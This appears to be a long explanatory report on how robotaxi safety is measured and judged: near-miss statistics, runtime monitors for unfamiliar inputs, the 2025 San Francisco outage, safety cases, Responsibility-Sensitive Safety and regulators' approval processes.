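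A target for reducing hard braking could make a car more dangerous. From 30 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 13 meters. If engineers kept it just under California's limit of 5 m/s², it would need about 18. But braking early and hard can improve the time to collision with whatever is ahead while making a crash from behind more likely. NHTSA investigated Cruise after its cars braked hard inappropriately and other vehicles ran into them, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

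Tuning can also make the extreme value method fail. Liu and colleagues repeated their Leeds test with simulated drivers that follow fixed rules. The times to collision formed several clusters, and every crash forecast was either zero or statistically invalid. A robotaxi programmed to keep certain distances might produce similar clusters.

### Failures that give no warning

Some failures happen without any near misses beforehand. In October 2021, software in a Pony.ai test car mistook a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location and shut itself down. The car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds. Nobody could have predicted the shutdown from the car's earlier distances to other vehicles.

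Other dangerous behavior never brings the car close to hitting anything. A robotaxi that enters an empty closed lane may have nothing ahead of it, so its time to collision stays high. A stopped car can block a fire engine without a near miss. During a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Near-miss measures also don't cover what a car does after a collision, such as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

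The most serious gap comes from using the car's own perception to identify near misses. If the software does not detect a pedestrian, it calculates no time to collision and does not brake for them. The car could pass within inches of the pedestrian without recording a near miss. To find these cases, a company needs a separate check, such as running a slower, more accurate detector on the recordings.

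### Detecting change within one fleet

Near misses and takeovers are most useful for comparing a company's new software release with its previous one. The cars, sensors and definitions can stay the same, and the company doesn't need to know how many near misses correspond to one crash, as long as that ratio is the same for both releases. It could run both at once, on similar streets at similar hours, so that neither the season nor changes in pedestrians' behavior favors one of them.

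A rise in near misses after a new release would be a good reason to stop the rollout and investigate, even before the first crash. A fall is weaker evidence of improvement, especially if engineers trained the release to reduce near misses. To get a more independent check, they can keep some measures out of training and use them only for evaluation.

A company with a large fleet can also test whether its near misses predict crashes. At its recent pace, Waymo would have about 200 injury crashes over 20 software releases, each used for four weeks. If the releases with more near misses did not also tend to have more crashes, Waymo would have little reason to keep using them to choose between releases.

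## Can a car tell when it has left the conditions it was tested for?

Near-miss counts can show over several weeks that a fleet's driving has become more dangerous, but a car entering thick fog needs a warning within seconds. To provide that warning, engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that checks while the car is driving whether conditions and the system's outputs remain within tested limits.

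Some limits are easy to check with a sensor or a map. For example, in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking system, heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimeters an hour, and a monitor can compare a rain reading with that threshold. It can check speed, light and location in the same way.

A car can be within all these limits and still receive an input unlike its training data, such as a person in bright yellow clothing on a dry afternoon. A rain gauge or map would not detect this, so the monitor has to compare the input itself with the training data.

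### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that tends to place similar scenes close together. Many detectors measure distance in this feature space. One that Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use for comparison stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new image is from its fifth-nearest neighbor among them. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

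d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new image's features, μ is the average of those features in the training data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between x and the average.

Other detectors measure disagreement among models. Engineers train several networks on the same data, so the networks tend to agree on familiar scenes but may differ on unfamiliar ones. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a version that needs less computation, called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off. These methods give no warning when the models all make the same mistake.

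A third approach uses reconstruction error. A network learns to compress images of ordinary driving into a short code and rebuild them. It should rebuild an unfamiliar scene badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. But the difference also depends on how much detail the scene contains, so the alarm may miss fog that was absent from the training images and go off on a busy, ordinary street.

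### What conformal prediction guarantees

Each of these methods produces a score, and engineers still have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using familiar examples held out of training. As *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains, the engineers choose an error rate α, score n held-out examples, and calculate

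k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the kth-smallest score. With 999 examples and an α of 1 percent, k is 990. The guarantee is then

P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

so a new familiar frame has at most a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm. This holds if the new frame and the 999 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and only the top ten ranks exceed the threshold.

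The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't promise that the monitor will detect anything. Random scores would satisfy it too.

Drift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If engineers set the threshold with summer recordings and winter darkness raises the scores, far more than 1 percent of ordinary winter frames may exceed it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested standard conformal prediction and a version designed to tolerate a limited shift. Both aimed to cover 90 percent of cases, but nearly all the results fell short. Even in data that was supposed to be familiar, the shift was larger than the second version allows.

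Engineers can partly correct for drift by weighting the held-out examples. If rain makes up 10 percent of those examples but 30 percent of current driving, each rainy example counts three times. Weighting cannot correct for snow if none of the examples include it.

### A test in simulated traffic

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested four monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed simulated sensor data, so it could make perception errors. Each monitor had to predict whether the car would crash within three seconds, both when other cars cut in on a highway and at a junction without traffic lights.

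The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag about 5 percent of safe frames, and then about 1 percent. The table shows what share of the frames leading up to a collision each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Safe-distance rules | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
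| Reconstruction error (SelfOracle) | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| Signals from all modules (FusionMonitor) | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |

FusionMonitor, the researchers' own design, learns from the outputs of perception, prediction, planning and control together. It did best throughout, but at the stricter setting it still missed more than 80 percent of the dangerous highway frames. Its training and testing used the same two kinds of scenario, so the results don't show how well it would work in unfamiliar ones.

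At the looser setting, 56 percent of FusionMonitor's alarms at the junction were correct, compared with 20 percent on the highway. One reason is that dangerous frames made up 8.7 percent of the junction test and only 2.7 percent of the highway test. Dangerous frames are far rarer on real roads than in either test.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar frames. The share of alarms that are right is

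95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 percent

At ten frames a second, the car would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 familiar frames.

Current detectors can be much worse than this example assumes. In *TRIM* (2026), the best version of a monitor for 3D object detection had a false-alarm rate of 76 percent when set to catch 95 percent of failures, and still 24 percent when set to catch only half.

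### Combining frames

A monitor can ignore brief flags by raising an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar frames come from ten encounters of ten frames each, and the monitor requires three flagged frames in a row. If false flags are independent, three in a row occur about once in a million frames. The monitor would then raise about ten correct alarms and one false one.

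But false flags also tend to persist, because a harmless, odd-looking truck stays in view. If they too come in runs of ten, the 9,999 false flags form about 1,000 runs, and still only about 1 percent of the alarms are right.

*LSRE* (2025) filtered its warnings over time, which cut the share of frames with false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 percent in 30 minutes of simulated normal driving. Filtering can also remove real warnings. In the highway test by Cheng and colleagues, SelfOracle at the 5 percent setting gave at least one warning before 97.3 percent of collisions. The share fell to 12 percent when the researchers required ten warnings in a row.

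A more flexible method adds up evidence from frame to frame. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats entry into unfamiliar conditions as a change in the errors of the car's predictions about other road users. A standard way to detect such a change is to keep a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln(g(e) / f(e)))

Here e is the latest prediction error, f(e) is how likely that error is in familiar conditions, and g(e) is how likely it is in unfamiliar ones. The total tends to stay near zero in familiar conditions and climb in unfamiliar ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h.

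If the errors are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h frames, where e is now the mathematical constant. Suppose each unfamiliar frame adds 0.5 to the total on average, and the car travels at 30 mph and processes ten frames a second.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed average time between false alarms | Typical delay | Distance driven in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Just under 2 minutes | 1.4 seconds | 19 m |
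| 14 | 33 hours | 2.8 seconds | 38 m |

Doubling the threshold makes false alarms rare, but the car travels another 19 meters before it reacts. That delay may be acceptable for gradually thickening fog, but not for an object in the road.

Confirming that false alarms are rare also takes a lot of driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors at rates between one false alarm every 30 seconds and one every two minutes, because its 50 minutes of test driving are not enough to measure a rate of one an hour. The 3/p formula requires three hours of driving without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one an hour.

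### Unfamiliar or dangerous?

Most unfamiliar things, such as a new mural beside the road, don't affect how the car should drive, even if their features are very unusual. The detector may also miss a pedestrian in dark clothing whose features are ordinary. A monitor can therefore do better by predicting failures that matter for driving than by flagging whatever is unfamiliar.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to predict when an object detector would miss a person. It compares the detector's features with those of a separate, general-purpose image model. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 percent with no monitor. Three methods that flag unfamiliar images raised the figure only to between 65.1 and 65.5 percent. The test used everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, but it shows that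 flagging unfamiliar images can add little when a detector often fails on ordinary ones.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar found a smaller difference in driving data (*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They rated each monitor by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where guessing gives 0.5. For a model that draws lane maps, the best measure of unfamiliarity scored 0.729, and a monitor trained on the model's internal features to predict errors scored 0.780. A monitor that used only the finished map scored 0.825.

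Adding the internal features to that last monitor did not clearly improve it, and the same was true for a model that plans the car's path. An outside assessor might therefore be able to build a useful monitor without access to the internals of a company's networks.

### Linking uncertainty to the design domain

A monitor can also combine the model's uncertainty with measurements of the weather and light. The method that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance published in July 2025 does this in four steps:

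1. List the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and the events that could lead to each one.
2. Arrange the events in a fault tree, which shows whether a hazard needs several events together or only one of them, and attach measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed.
3. Convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and add evidence about the training data, the model's uncertainty and the quality of testing.
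4. While driving, enter the current conditions and calculate the probability that the object detector is working safely.

For example, suppose the detector is reliable 95 percent of the time in light rain and 70 percent in heavy rain. If the sensors indicate an 80 percent chance that the rain is heavy, confidence in the detector is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 75 percent. The car could slow down as this confidence falls, instead of treating 0.76 centimeters of rain an hour as safe and 0.78 as unsafe.

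In this approach, a condition affects the result only if someone has linked it to a hazard. This addresses relevance directly, but it means the method can't account for conditions that nobody listed, except through the model's own uncertainty. Experts estimate the initial probabilities, which engineers can update with data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method on simulated parking but reported no detection or false-alarm rates.

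They also used simulation results to learn more precise limits for the domain. Some of the printed rules contradict each other. In certain light and fog, one rule puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. This may be only a mistake in a demonstration, but a car would need consistent rules to tell whether it is inside the domain.

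### What the car can do after an alarm

Slowing down is a good response to an uncertain alarm because it does little harm if the alarm is false. A car can stop from 20 mph in less than half the distance it needs from 30 mph, and its sensors have more time to examine the scene. However, repeated sudden braking could cause rear-end crashes.

The car can also send a request for help to remote staff, if there is time for an answer. This works only if false alarms are rare. If each car raised one false alarm a minute, a fleet of 3,000 would send 180,000 needless requests an hour, more than 20 times as many as 70 agents could answer at 30 seconds each. Staff who mostly receive false alarms may also start approving requests out of habit.

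If the car can't continue, it has to perform a fallback maneuver, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. The right choice depends on where the car is. Stopping at a curb is usually safe, but stopping in a freeway lane or across a fire station's exit can create a new danger. The maneuver also relies on the car's perception, and a perception problem may be the reason the car can't continue.

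### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer.

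This worked for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park its cars or return them to their depots. It had started returning some at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

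Not all of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more were at dark signals, and Waymo says some had ordinary causes such as traffic. In more than 96 percent of them, the car then drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 *robotaxis* stalled, but Waymo's filing shows that this figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

SFCTA reports that Waymo's stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

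Requesting confirmation was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but hundreds of cars did so at once for the same reason. If remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and the cars make 800, then after an hour there is a backlog of 200 and a new request waits 20 minutes for an agent. Waymo said it had introduced the requests early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

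Remote help can fail in other ways during a disaster. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Stanford CIS, a research center on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

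*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request help at dark signals. This should shorten the queue for help, but it removes a human check. Police directed traffic at some intersections during the outage, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals. One of the two Waymo recalls described in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) concerned following such signals.

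Stopping caused trouble again in November 2026, when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping is much safer than driving into deep water, but a company can avoid some of these stops by keeping its cars off streets that are likely to flood.

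### Monitoring the whole fleet

A car at a dark traffic signal can't tell from that signal alone whether one light has failed or a whole district has lost power. Reports of dark signals from dozens of cars within a few minutes show a wider outage. Since the outage, Waymo has added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so it can respond sooner.

Combining data from many cars can also reveal gradual drift. The main weakness of conformal prediction is that its guarantees can fail when conditions change, and *WATCH* (2025) uses the same method to test for such changes. Each new score gets a p-value, roughly the share of held-out scores that are at least as high. If conditions haven't changed, about 1 percent of the p-values will be below 0.01. A share that stays above 1 percent is evidence that the new data differ from the old.

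Suppose 3,000 cars each record ten p-values a day. By chance, one car would record a value below 0.01 about once in ten days, so it would take months to notice a 30 percent increase. The whole fleet would record about 300 such values a day, usually within about 34 of that number, so a 30 percent increase, to 390, would be noticeable on the first day.

This calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but many cars may pass the same new billboard or drive through the same storm. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related problem, in which forecasts that overlap in time have correlated errors even when nothing has changed. Engineers can space out the readings and compare the count with its normal day-to-day variation. They also need to recalculate the held-out scores after each software update, which can change them even if the roads stay the same.

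The number of unfamiliar inputs, whether rising or steady, doesn't show how well the cars are driving. Every car in the fleet could miss the same kind of pedestrian without any unusual scores. To look for such failures, a company can have people review a random sample of recordings, including those that no monitor flagged. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians and find no missed detections, they can be 95 percent confident that the cars miss fewer than about one in 1,000. Repeating the review each month would show any large change in that rate, even if the monitors had missed it.

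## How is the evidence combined into a decision to deploy?

Before releasing a driverless car, a company may have crash records, simulation results, near-miss counts and logs from its monitors. No formula combines all of these into a decision, so developers organize them in a structured argument called a safety case.

### A safety case for a taxi in rain

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a rainy city. It limits the service to rain of up to 10 millimeters an hour and to streets with speed limits up to 45 mph. Its main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions. The table breaks this claim into four smaller ones, with evidence invented for this example.

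| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops driving before the rain gets too heavy | A sensor measures the rain, and the car parks at the limit | The car parked correctly in all 500 track tests | Spray from a truck can blind the car in lighter rain |
| It detects pedestrians in permitted rain | People checked its detections against recordings | No misses in 3,000 encounters, so it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000 | Few of the encounters were at night |
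| It can stop in time on wet roads | The planner assumes braking of only 4 m/s² | Cars with worn tires reached 5 m/s² on a wet track | Oil or standing water could reduce grip further |
| It injures fewer people in rain than human drivers do | Its record in another rainy city carries over | One injury crash in 2 million rainy miles, so the rate is probably below 2.4 per million, compared with 4 for people | An older release drove most of those miles |

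The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and it can be wrong even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the crash record from the other city could be correct but still be a poor predictor of the new release's safety.

Small doubts also add up. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80 percent. One false claim wouldn't necessarily cause a crash, but the company needs to know which claims the service depends on most. It can then collect more evidence for those claims, or avoid the doubt by restricting the service, for instance to daylight hours.

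The most serious problem may be a claim that nobody thought to include. This table has no row for flooded roads. The rain limit doesn't rule them out, since water can stay on a road long after heavy rain stops.

### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Three standards help developers find gaps in their evidence. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as water getting into a radar's wiring. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how easily someone could keep control. In a driverless car, they can't count on a driver to take control. Hazards with higher ratings require stricter limits on hardware failures and stricter rules for developing software.

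*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car with no malfunction can still crash because its software makes a bad decision. ISO 21448 addresses hazards in which every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera might mistake headlights reflected in a wet road for an oncoming car.

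Engineers using ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely. They can reduce the known unsafe scenarios by improving the software or restricting the conditions the car drives in. To reduce the unknown unsafe ones, they have to search for them in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

Engineers can use the number of hazards seen only once to estimate how often new kinds will appear, even though they can't count the kinds they haven't seen. Suppose they find 40 kinds of hazard in 10,000 hours of driving in rain, and five of those occur only once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate gives a chance of about 5 in 10,000 that the next hour will bring a new kind. A single car would meet one about every 2,000 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 cars would meet one about every two hours. The estimate holds only while driving conditions stay similar.

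Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which Liu and colleagues describe as a standard for assessing the safety case as a whole. It sets no maximum crash rate. Developers can choose their own methods, but they must address a long list of topics or justify leaving any out. They must also keep checking their claims after release. In the rain example, if reviewers found five missed pedestrians in the next 1,000 encounters, the company would have to treat its second claim as false, even if nobody had been hurt.

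### How Waymo decides

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company reviews. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company reviews them before releasing software updates that affect safety, entering new areas or introducing a new vehicle.

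Some criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have completed their hazard analyses and dealt with reported bugs. Others concern how the car is likely to drive. Waymo predicts collision rates from real and simulated collisions and near collisions, then compares those rates with human benchmarks at each level of severity. Other criteria cover traffic law, behavior around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

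At Waymo, each method has an owner who reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision. The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

The leaders weigh the twelve results together because, as Favarò and colleagues explain, nobody can yet calculate one total risk from such different kinds of evidence. A poor result on one criterion doesn't automatically block a release, although single events have blocked releases in the past.

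The Safety Board also decides how to release the software. It can restrict the conditions the cars drive in, roll the software out gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage among cities. For example, it might set the same rain limit everywhere but allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather.

This process is more informative than a bare assurance that the cars are safe, but Waymo published the criteria without its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely. The company can also miss failures that a criterion covers. Waymo described its check on traffic law in May 2025, but a release that August led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

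### A rule with a mathematical guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a different kind of evidence, a mathematical proof that a car following certain rules won't cause a crash. Their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules into formulas. One rule is not to hit another car from behind, for which the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

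Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the car ahead brakes at B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are going 20 meters per second (45 mph), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

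d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 meters

In the proof, the car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car brakes at b or harder after its response time. The formula leaves just enough room for the car to avoid contact as it responds and brakes. Once the distance is safe again, the same reasoning applies the next time the car ahead brakes.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the car behind could hit it at about 16 mph. Assuming the car ahead could stop instantly would remove this risk, but the safe distance would grow to 54 meters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, including different ones for wet or icy roads. If rain reduces the guaranteed braking of the car behind to 4 m/s² while the car ahead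 can still brake at 8, the safe distance rises from 29 to 40 meters.

The guarantee also depends on correct perception. If the software estimates that the car ahead is going 22 meters per second when it is going 20, it will follow about 5 meters too closely. If it doesn't detect the car at all, it won't apply the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose making them rare enough by using independent sensing systems. Using several systems helps much less if they share causes of failure.

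A car that follows RSS can still be in a crash, since other drivers can hit it. In a safety case, the proof could support the claim that the planner keeps a safe distance when it has accurate information. The company would need other evidence that the information is accurate and that the proof's assumptions suit the road.

### What regulators check before service begins

Governments differ in how much of this evidence they examine before allowing cars on the road.

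| Rules | Decision before service | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | In force, with several standards under revision |
| California | The DMV issues a permit, and another agency authorizes passenger service | In force, with new DMV rules adopted in April 2026 |
| European Union | A public authority approves each type of vehicle | In force, mostly for small numbers of vehicles |
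| United Nations | Depends on the country applying the rules | Adopted in June 2026, but countries still have to apply them |
| Britain | The government authorizes vehicles and licenses operators | Law passed in 2024, with full operation planned for 2027 |
| China | Authorities allow services under pilot programs and local permits | Mandatory national standard in the approval process as of June 2026 |

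In the United States, federal standards mostly cover the vehicle and its equipment, not how software drives it. NHTSA learns about bad driving from crash reports, complaints and its own investigations, and it can then seek a recall. This lets companies introduce new technology quickly, but the public may be exposed to a fault before the agency knows about it.

In California, state regulators must also approve a deployment before service begins. The DMV approves where and in what conditions a company may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. After the DMV approved a larger operating domain for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo sought the commission's approval for its updated passenger safety plan. The DMV can later restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

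In the European Union, authorities or their technical services assess an automated driving system before approving it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) keeps a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. The limit reduces the harm an unforeseen fault could do. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the Commission lifted the limit on March 24, but only for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h.

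On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that countries can implement this regulation through self-certification. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, test their cars, prepare a safety case and monitor the cars in service. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the cars must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

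The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft rules relied on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and reach different decisions. Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months to object.

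Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. As of June 2025, the government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

China helped write the UN rules and is preparing stricter national ones. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the national rules will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that China had finished drafting its mandatory standard by late June and that it was going through approval. It includes standardized test scenarios.

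### What the Cybercab audit covers

Tesla's Cybercab shows that American certification covers little of how a car drives. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that it met every applicable federal standard, then began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

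On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it must answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The agency wants to know what data Tesla relied on and whether Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to a car with no driver. For example, the federal brake standard requires a foot control (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Tesla responded by the extended deadline of October 30 but marked its entire answer confidential.

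Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. Zoox did so for its own car without a steering wheel and received approval in July for limited commercial service (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). But an exemption would have limited production, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla plans to build millions of Cybercabs.

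The audit concerns whether Tesla certified the car properly. The certification could be valid or invalid regardless of how well the software drives, so the result wouldn't show how often the Cybercab fails to detect a pedestrian.

NHTSA handles complaints about driving separately. In September 2026, someone petitioned it to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and provided links to three videos. On October 9, the agency opened a review of the Cybercab and Tesla's Model Y robotaxis to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

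The gap between American certification and a safety case may narrow. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only drive themselves, though these cars would still have to meet the same stopping distances. EVwire reports that the agency is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave in real-world driving. Until it finishes them, certification can't take the place of a safety case.

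### How safe is safe enough?

Even with complete evidence, people disagree about how much risk to accept. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued against waiting for nearly perfect cars. Across many modeled futures, they compared releasing cars that were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Earlier release saved more lives in the long run, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

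In a simplified example, self-driving cars replace 1 percent of American driving, which would cause about 363 deaths a year with human drivers. The cars are 10 percent safer than people in the first year, 20 percent in the second, and so on up to 50 percent in the fifth. Releasing them now instead of in five years would save about 540 lives, and more if experience on the road made them improve faster.

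This calculation depends on knowing that the cars are safer than human drivers at the start. If they begin 20 percent more dangerous and improve at the same pace, releasing them five years sooner saves no lives overall, because the early deaths cancel out the lives saved later. If they begin 30 percent more dangerous, early release results in about 180 more deaths.

A company can't drive enough before release to establish a 10 percent improvement in safety, because that would take about 51 billion miles. Its predictions might still justify a limited release, but the improvement would be unproven.

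Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a real improvement in the average isn't enough, partly because the risk may shift from some people to others. Suppose human drivers would kill 75 people in cars and 25 pedestrians over some distance, while a self-driving fleet would kill 40 people in cars and 35 pedestrians. The fleet causes 25 percent fewer deaths overall but kills 40 percent more pedestrians, who never chose to use it. Another company's record might show this pattern, but Waymo's doesn't, since its injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen even more than its injury crashes overall.

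Koopman and Widen also object to using a good average safety record to excuse negligent driving. In court, years of safe driving wouldn't excuse a person who ran a red light and killed someone. By the same reasoning, a low crash rate shouldn't excuse a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus.

Applied strictly, this would rule out every self-driving car, because any large fleet will sometimes make a mistake that would be negligent in a person. A more workable rule would require companies to look for such behavior and promptly stop or restrict it once they know about it. Doing so often reduces the overall benefit only slightly. For example, Waymo could have stopped driving near Austin's schools at pickup and drop-off times, as the school district asked, and kept operating everywhere else.

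Favarò and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between judging average results and judging behavior in single events, and Waymo uses both. That is the right approach, but it doesn't settle what the standard should be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that society will want self-driving cars to cause one-thousandth as many deaths as human drivers. The British and UN rules instead use a competent human driver as the reference. This is less demanding than a thousandfold reduction in deaths but stricter than matching the average human driver, because that average includes drunk drivers. Applying the rules still requires a definition of competent driving that is precise enough to measure.

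### Checking the developer's judgment

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the car. They can be honest and still favor evidence that supports release. Suppose a car fails 40 of 10,000 simulated tests. Engineers review the failures, find that simulator errors caused 20 of them, and report only the other 20, but nobody reviews the 9,960 passes. If similar errors hid 20 real failures among those passes, the true number of failures is still 40.

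Waymo tries to limit this kind of confirmation bias. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how people who aren't responsible for the company's safety methods write the safety case. Those who are responsible check that it describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some errors, but all these people work for Waymo.

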